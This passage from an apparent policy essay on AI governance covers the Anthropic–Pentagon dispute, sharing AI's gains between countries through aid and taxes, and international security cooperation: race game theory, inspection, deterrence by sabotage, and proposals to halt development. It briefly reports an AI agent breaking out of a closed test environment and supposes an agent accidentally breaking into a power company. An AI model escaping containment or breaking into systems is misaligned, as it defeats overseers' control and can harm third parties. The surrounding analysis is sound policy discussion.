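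Outsiders cannot check how well OpenAI's limits work, as The Intercept (2026) complained. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the military had wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that phrase was not in the final contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiate in private and can change their terms without telling the public. A citizen whom the Pentagon monitored could not sue to enforce those terms.

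### Who should have the final say

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Officials may also have secret information that the company lacks, and soldiers need to know in advance what their equipment will do.

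One argument against requiring suppliers to allow every lawful use is that some uses, such as the mass analysis of purchased data, are lawful only because legislators never imagined them. The Pentagon also writes some of the rules that decide what is lawful, including Directive 3000.09. Under such a requirement, a defense secretary could loosen the directive and then make the supplier help with uses the directive used to forbid. Ordinarily, a supplier can decline to sell something and the government can buy it from someone else.

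To test both principles, suppose Congress passes a law to use AI to catch tax evasion by the very rich, and 70% of voters support it. The developer of the best model refuses to let the tax office use the model because the company's chief executive thinks the tax is unjust. Like Anthropic, this developer is refusing a lawful use openly and in advance. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would be furious at this one, but a right to refuse is worth little if it covers only popular refusals.

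The harm from the refusal depends on the alternatives. If four other developers offer similar models, the tax office can buy from one of them, and an open-weight model a few months behind might do as well. If no other model can do the job, or if all the developers refuse together, a few executives have in effect repealed an act of Congress. Congress would then be justified in requiring a developer to provide the service at a fair price, with the developer free to challenge the order in court. A developer that withdrew its model halfway through the tax season would also be exercising a veto, even if it had competitors, because the tax office would need time to switch.

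Public support alone should not decide what governments may do with AI. If 70% of voters wanted AI to monitor a religious minority, courts should forbid it, and a developer would be right to refuse to help even before a court ruled.

By this test, Anthropic did not have a veto. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI signed within days. The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude and to reject any arrangement that required a phone call during an operation. But it was not justified in trying to cut Anthropic off from customers that had nothing to do with the military, just as the tax office should not be able to ruin the developer that turned it down.

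Because the government could go to a competitor, Anthropic had no veto, and its refusal gave the public only weak protection. Only a law could bind every agency and supplier. If Congress had already banned the bulk purchase of Americans' data, that use would not have been lawful, and Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had less to disagree about.

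## Sharing AI's gains between countries

Congress could limit what American agencies do with AI and decide how Americans share its profits, but 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote there. The leading AI developers are American and most of their closest rivals are Chinese, so two governments can tax most of the profits, while people in any country could lose their jobs. Many poorer countries earn money by answering calls, entering data or writing software for customers abroad, and AI could take over much of that work.

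A national dividend would leave these countries out. The yearly payment of about $1,029 from Sanders's fund would fall to $43 if the fund paid everyone on Earth equally. Yet OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and Google DeepMind's mission also refers to everyone.

### Forms of sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits. Some supporters want to reduce poverty, while others want poorer countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves. Governments that lead in AI may want allies, customers or support for safety rules. These motives can conflict, because a government that shares AI to gain influence has a reason to keep the recipient dependent.

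| Form of sharing | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap access to models | Helps people with work and study immediately | The provider can end it, and it needs an internet connection |
| Compute and data centres | Local developers can build and run their own systems | They need electricity and skilled staff, and a ruler could use them for surveillance |
| Technology transfer, including training and data | Nobody can take back what people have learned | Skilled people may emigrate, and dangerous abilities may spread |
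| Money | Recipients can spend it on what they need most | Donors may break their promises, and officials may steal it |
| Shares in AI companies | Their value rises if AI profits grow | Dividends may be small for years |

Even ordinary prices are too high for many people. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, or at least 21% of average income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Many people also lack internet access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) puts the share of people in low-income countries who have it at 27%.

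Some benefits will spread without any special effort, an objection Dennis and colleagues consider. Osborne (2026) reports in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that Vietnam and Pakistan are among the top users of OpenAI's tools for carrying out complex tasks. Osborne runs OpenAI's country partnerships and has an interest in showing that they can work anywhere, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that only rich countries can use advanced AI.

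Compute is scarcer, and only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough of it, according to a United Nations figure in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Donors could pay for time on data centres abroad, which is flexible but easy to cut off, or several countries could share a facility, as European countries share the CERN physics laboratory. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks help pay for compute, with published criteria and independent review of who gets it. But compute is of little use without skilled people, and Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

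Sharing the methods for building advanced AI could make a country more independent than sharing access to the systems would, but it could also help more people build dangerous ones. Having more developers might also increase the pressure to cut safety tests short. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people companies serve poorly. If the body offered these systems as a service, it could keep safeguards in place, but its members would have to agree on who could use the most powerful models.

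Money avoids most of these dangers, but governments have a poor record of giving it. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. An international fund that owned AI shares would depend less on yearly budgets. Its value would tend to rise with AI's success, so it could partly insure countries that lost work to AI. The fund would still need someone to donate the shares or the money to buy them.

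A donor can use any form of sharing to coerce a recipient that comes to rely on it. Suppose a country trains fewer nurses because a donated AI system helps each nurse see more patients, and the donor then threatens to withdraw the system unless the country sides with the donor in a trade dispute. The country might have been safer with a smaller gift that it could keep, such as an open-weight model and the machines to run it.

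### Taxing AI where people use it

A country that can tax the AI its residents buy does not have to rely on donations to share in AI's gains. But *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), explains that tax treaties since 1928 have let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a sufficient physical presence there. An AI developer can serve millions of people without that presence. *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (Saadoun, 2026) reports that Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there.

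Suppose a country imports $1 billion of AI services a year from American developers that have no office there. Consumers buy $300 million of this and businesses buy $700 million. The developers make a profit of 20%, or $200 million.

| Tax | Who collects it | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 21% US tax on the developers' profits | United States | $42 million, before any deductions |
| 10% token tax on all use | Importing country | $100 million |
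| 10% token tax that exempts businesses | Importing country | $30 million |
| 15% value-added tax, which businesses can reclaim | Importing country | $45 million |
| 3% digital services tax on all sales | Importing country | $30 million |

A token tax raises revenue for the user's country, wherever the model runs, because it applies to the customer's bill. Irwin and colleagues consider this one of its main advantages. In the example, however, their exemption for businesses cuts the revenue by 70%, and an ordinary value-added tax raises more. More than 60 countries already require foreign sellers to register for and pay such a tax on digital services or cheap imported goods. Hebous and colleagues consider it the least harmful of the options they compare. They estimate that fully taxing digital services, domestic and foreign, could bring in up to 7.7% of total tax revenue in low-income countries.

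A foreign company does not always bear the cost of a tax collected from it. If competition has already pushed prices down to costs, developers have to add the tax to their prices, so the importing country's residents pay most of it. A developer with no rivals and almost no running costs would bear nearly all of a percentage tax on its sales, because it already charges the price that brings in the most revenue, and the tax does not change which price that is. Taxes on sales therefore capture foreign profits best when those profits are largest.

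So far, customers seem to bear at least some of the cost of digital services taxes. Hebous and colleagues found that countries imported fewer digital services after adopting these taxes, which suggests that prices rose. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm (2026) oppose taxes aimed specifically at AI, partly because people ultimately bear them, and prefer to tax the economic rents of digital companies.

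None of the taxes in the table would help a country that lost its exports to AI. Suppose American banks spend $1 billion a year on call centres in the Philippines, then replace them with AI that costs $300 million. The banks use the AI in the United States, so the US government would collect both the token tax and the tax on the developer's profits. The banks and their customers would keep the $700 million in savings. The Philippines would lose the wages and the tax on them, and would have no new sales to tax. If a Philippine bank had replaced its own call centre, the savings would have stayed in the country, where the government could tax them. Countries that export services therefore need money or shares from abroad more than they need a token tax.

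Governments are negotiating a UN tax treaty that could give countries more right to tax foreign companies' profits. African countries have proposed letting countries tax companies where customers pay and the companies engage with the market. If a treaty let the importing country in the example tax all of the developers' profits at 25%, the country would collect $50 million, slightly more than from the value-added tax. The treaty could be ready for adoption in 2027, but the United States has left the talks. An earlier OECD plan, which would have covered fewer than 100 multinational companies, has stalled.

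The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries with digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce token taxes in groups, because retaliation against a large market would cost the United States more. This could work for the European Union, but a small country that depends on exports to the United States would take a greater risk by joining.

### What companies and governments offer

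OpenAI's main international programme is closer to a business deal than to aid. In May 2025, OpenAI offered to help partner countries build data centres, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and set up a start-up fund with local and OpenAI money (OpenAI, 2025). In return, the partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI would coordinate the partnerships with the US government. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a rich country. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with a fifth of that capacity due in 2026, and Emirati investment in American data centres.

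OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", but the data centres could strengthen an Emirati government that citizens cannot vote out. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said the company would also work with countries that could not afford such projects (Fortune, 2025). The first partners OpenAI named for its education programme, in January 2026, included no low-income countries. They were Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and an association of Italian universities.

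Other company programmes focus on poorer countries. In July 2025, Google announced $37 million for AI research, training and infrastructure in Africa. That equals roughly three hours of the $100 billion profit its parent company, Alphabet, made in 2024. In November 2025, Anthropic joined Rwanda's government and the training company ALX in a plan to offer a learning assistant built on Claude to hundreds of thousands of people across Africa. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in money, technology and support to improve basic health care in African countries, starting with Rwanda.

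These programmes can also win customers. A student who learns to program with Claude may later choose it at work, and a ministry that stores its records with one company will find it harder to switch. Free lessons still have value, and a company may run a profitable programme for longer than a charitable one. But companies looking for customers will tend to choose places where people can eventually pay. A grant that recipients could spend on a competitor's model would be clearer evidence of generosity.

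Governments also mix aid with competition for influence. The United States announced a partnership in 2024 that pledged $100 million for AI access and skills in developing countries. In 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of American chips, models and software as a package. China has promised AI infrastructure and services to developing countries since 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China has published few figures for these offers. Its companies' open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, may be worth more to poorer countries than the offers are.

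In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for this work, financed by voluntary contributions. That is about 45 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting up such funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. The World Bank already lends for digital projects, so it could start faster than a new organisation.

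### The claims of other countries

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It describes a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London who invented forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for generations to protect their business. The forceps could have saved mothers and babies who died during that time. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free.

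Need is the best reason to put the poorest countries first. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Giving each of them another dollar a day would cost at most $300 billion a year, somewhat more than Nvidia now earns. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that an argument from basic needs does not settle who must pay and loses its force once people have enough. It would therefore support large payments to poor people in Malawi but not to people in Switzerland, though neither country has a leading AI developer.

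Other countries have also contributed to AI, but contribution is a poor basis for dividing the gains between countries. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that many frontier models learn from public research papers, medical databases and scientific software. Workers in Kenya labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI for take-home pay of less than $2 an hour, and they have a strong claim to better pay. However, much of the text that models learn from is in English, so a payment for each page would favour the United States and Britain over Malawi. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh instead treat knowledge as something humanity has built together, which gives everyone a claim but does not give more to the people who contributed most.

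AI can also harm countries that did not build it. A pandemic started with an AI system's help would cross borders, and a worker in Manila can lose a job because of a decision in New York. Exposure to such risks supports a right to protection, and to compensation for those harmed, more directly than a right to an equal share of profits. The worker in Manila needs an income, while a country at risk of a pandemic may benefit more from vaccines and a say in safety rules.

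An American legislator could reply that governments owe most to their own citizens, who elect and fund them. This is a good reason for Americans to receive most of the revenue from American taxes, but not all. Suppose the United States collected $100 billion a year from AI companies and sent 5% abroad. Each American would give up about $15 a year. The money could pay $1,000 each to five million people living on less than $3 a day, roughly doubling many of their incomes.

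Even if the US government may put Americans first, companies are still bound by their own promises, and OpenAI cannot keep its promise by helping only Americans. A duty to Americans also does not justify punishing other countries for taxing sales to their own residents. In 2024, for example, Kenya introduced a tax on foreign companies that earn money there through digital services. Letting Kenya collect that tax does not require Americans to give it anything.

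## International security cooperation

Countries that disagree about how to share AI's profits might still agree to limit its dangers. But a government that held back its own developers would worry that a rival was not doing the same. That worry also weakens domestic oversight, because legislators who want to stop a dangerous model will hear that another country is about to build one.

### Why rivals race

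Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to hold back from dangerous AI development or race ahead. The table shows invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, in which they cut safety tests short and neither gets far ahead. But A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets a payoff of 10 instead of 8 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race. Promises to hold back don't change this, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

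Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Suppose one country cheats by starting a secret project, and inspectors have an 80% chance of finding it early enough for the other country to catch up. If they find it, both countries race and each get a payoff of 3. If they miss it, the cheater gets 10 and the other country gets 0. On average, the cheater gets 4.4 and the other country gets 2.4.

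| With inspectors | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 2.4, 4.4 |
| A races | 4.4, 2.4 | 3, 3 |

A now does better by holding back if B does too. If A were sure that B would race, it would still race, because racing gives it 3 and holding back gives it 2.4. The two countries therefore still need some trust, but very little, because A should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-seven chance that B will too.

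With these scores, inspectors need only a 29% chance of finding cheating in time to remove the incentive to cheat. If winning alone were scored at 30, because the winner could dominate every other country for good, they would need an 81% chance. But a government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would see little to gain from winning alone. If it scored winning alone below 8, it would have no reason to cheat and would only need to know that its rival felt the same way.

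Amodei thinks a lead in AI would give a country a very large advantage. His June essay says that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anyone who accepts that comparison should want very good inspectors before agreeing to limit AI development.

### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model is hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs around 140 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Governments could register every chip at the factory and count the chips at data centres. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of a declared training run to check that its records were genuine.

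Research is much harder to monitor, because a few people can test a better training method on a small number of chips. Governments would also have to find chips that companies bought before the register began, and they would worry that inspectors might steal commercial or military secrets.

Inspectors are also less likely to catch a secret project that finishes quickly. If they have a 25% chance each month of finding the project and it takes six months, they have an 82% chance of finding it before it finishes. If AI does so much of the research that the project takes two months, their chance falls to 44%. A 44% chance would still deter cheating when winning alone is worth 10, but not when it is worth 30. Slowing the use of AI in AI research would therefore make an agreement easier to verify.

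Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Anthropic said that all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Under their 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's compliance. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of building a banned missile. An AI agreement would need inspections for as long as it lasted, because a developer can restart training much faster than a country can rebuild a missile force.

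### Four designs

Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on rival states' ability to sabotage one another's AI projects. OpenAI wants an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft plan for a halt led by the United States and China.

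| Design | Members | Inducements | Enforcement | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Shared chips and mutual defence | Export controls and exclusion | Strengthens democracies against autocracies, but could leave the United States dominant |
| Deterrence | None, since it needs no treaty | Safety from sabotage | Cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks | Could stop one state from dominating, but gives smaller countries no say |
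| International body | Countries with leading developers, and perhaps all others | Assurance that rivals will slow down too | OpenAI has not specified it | Depends on who controls the body |
| Halt led by the United States and China | Both countries, then others | Safety from a rival's superintelligence | Compute limits, chip tracking and inspections | Stops any company from building superintelligence, but gives two governments great power |

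### A coalition of democracies

Members of Amodei's coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei hopes the benefits of membership would draw in other countries until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

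Part of this plan already exists in the form of export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could help China catch up. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in compute partly to these controls.

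The US lead in compute has produced only a short lead in models. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, yet the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public models by just 93 days. Without the export controls, China might have caught up already, and compute could matter more as AI does more of the research. But the controls depend on politics, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

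Several critics fear that the coalition would intensify the AI race. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes the Cold War comparison in its title, and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to treating China as an existential threat and favours working through international institutions. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial interests behind Amodei's proposals, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

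The critics are right that China's government has strong reasons to speed up, steal models and build its own chips if falling three years behind would leave the country helpless. Amodei's answer, in his September plan, is for the United States to keep its export controls while pursuing safety talks and coordination with China. A coalition with a secure lead could slow down without losing it, but that requires a lead longer than 93 days.

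The United States could also dominate the other members. In June 2026, its order on Fable 5 covered all foreign nationals, including those of allies, and cut off every user for 19 days. Amodei would leave each country full authority over its own affairs, so his outline would not prevent a repeat. The allies have some power because ASML is in the Netherlands and TSMC is in Taiwan. They could demand a treaty that barred any member from cutting off another without notice and a vote.

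### Deterrence between rivals

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building AI that could let it dominate all other states, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack its computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists because data centres are vulnerable.

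In the payoff table, spies would replace inspectors, and sabotage would further reduce the payoff for a country that raced. No government would have to trust another or wait for a treaty. But AI improves gradually, whereas a missile launch can be detected within minutes by early-warning systems, so two governments could disagree about when a project had become dangerous. China might mistake a new American data centre that mostly runs hospital software for one training a military superintelligence, and start a war by attacking a harmless project.

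To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and make the work inside them more transparent. These measures are sensible, but states that agreed to all of them would almost have an inspection treaty. Sabotage may also only delay a rival's progress. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed thousands more.

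Deterrence could keep one state from dominating the others, but it could also make each government more powerful at home. A government expecting sabotage would want to keep its best AI projects secret and under military protection, where legislators and journalists could see little of them.

### An international body

OpenAI has wanted an international body for AI for years. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* compared such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki said the organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, is less ambitious. It focuses on shared standards, common measurements and incident reports, and says the United States should lead.

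The IAEA can report violations, but it relies on the UN Security Council to punish them, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution. In 2003, North Korea left the treaty that the agency monitors, and it tested a nuclear weapon three years later. An AI agency would struggle even more to punish the United States or China. It could still be useful, because the inspectors in the payoff table remove the advantage of cheating without punishing anyone, by letting the other country find out in time to respond.

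A body that decided who could train the next model would hold enormous power. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, but that it did not yet know how to design a process for this. The body could let any major member pause a training run, but require a wide majority to extend the pause.

A slowdown could also protect whichever developer was ahead. Suppose the body stopped all new training for a year when one developer had an unreleased model six months ahead of any other. That developer could spend the year using the model to win customers, while its competitors could not catch up. A fair rule would limit how the developer used the model during the halt or require it to give others access on equal terms.

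### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's proposed rules for developers would start to apply. This would make it illegal to train new frontier models, but people could keep using existing AI. Companies would have to declare smaller runs, down to 10^22 operations, and keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, so one small hidden cluster would pose little threat.

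Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit on computing power. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in just over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research as well, and governments would have to watch the people able to do it. There are few enough experts to make this possible, but the ban would give governments a reason to monitor scientists who had done nothing wrong.

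Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits. The first reason is weaker if China has signed the agreement and inspectors can verify compliance. The second depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much good existing models could still do.

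Two governments would also gain control over a technology that everyone uses, and the citizens of one of those countries cannot vote their government out. Giving other countries a vote on when to end the halt would help, though Washington and Beijing might both refuse to be outvoted.

### The statements of 30 November 2026

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to Constantin, the first of the evolving limits they proposed would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment.

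The statement recommends perplexity as a way to measure progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For each token in a text, testers record p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

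The loss of OpenAI's models on private computer code, which the company keeps out of training, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when the models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. The measure takes few resources and does not depend on choosing particular exam questions. Publishing the scores gave competitors useful information about OpenAI's progress.

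On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which they reward a model for good results. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. The difference came from training after the stage that loss measures.

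A limit on perplexity would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models of the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Progress might be faster than that if the cap made developers put all their effort into reinforcement learning. Each company tests on its own private code, so scores from different companies are not comparable. Comparing them would require an outside tester to hold a common set of text that no developer had seen.

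Amodei's essay of the same day focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, speeding up the next round. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait before using a new frontier model for this research. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, compared with the 60 to 90 days he proposes for the law, according to Parekh. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

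Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that runaway self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. The 14-day waits would then add only 12 weeks, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, which is enough time for a government to act. But a single 90-day wait is about as long as the best Chinese open-weight model's lag behind the frontier, so American developers will resist the law unless China adopts something similar. The main value of Anthropic's experiment may be in showing whether a company can keep its best model out of its own research and prove it to the evaluators inside the company.

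None of these commitments is binding. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and can end it. OpenAI named no first limit, no outside checker and no penalty. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since OpenAI says it has already made a real sacrifice by pausing training, but outsiders cannot yet hold the company to its commitments.

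*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written after Amodei's September essay, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which generally forbids them to restrict output together. Pachocki's plan might reduce that risk, because each company would adopt the limits individually. Legislation would remove more of the risk and also cover developers that did not volunteer. But even a good American law would not bind Chinese developers. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Anthropic has understated how hard self-improving AI would be to control.

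### Where governments stand

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said that the next round would take place in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

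The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the agreement sets no limits on AI development and gives neither side inspectors. The two presidents also disagree about the danger. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control.

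American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also calls for AI to stay under human control. It opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, a description that comes close to fitting Amodei's coalition. China later proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would include developing countries. The organization could give China a leading role in setting rules, much as OpenAI's September plan would for the United States.

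Britain has reportedly proposed an AI compact within the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. The group has the right members for an agreement between rivals, but its declarations are not binding. The declarations from the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, are not binding either, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the one from Paris in 2025. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

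The most prominent binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies only to countries that ratify it, and it lets them exempt activities that protect national security. Export controls are also binding, but they are designed to preserve a lead in AI rather than slow the race to develop it.

After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
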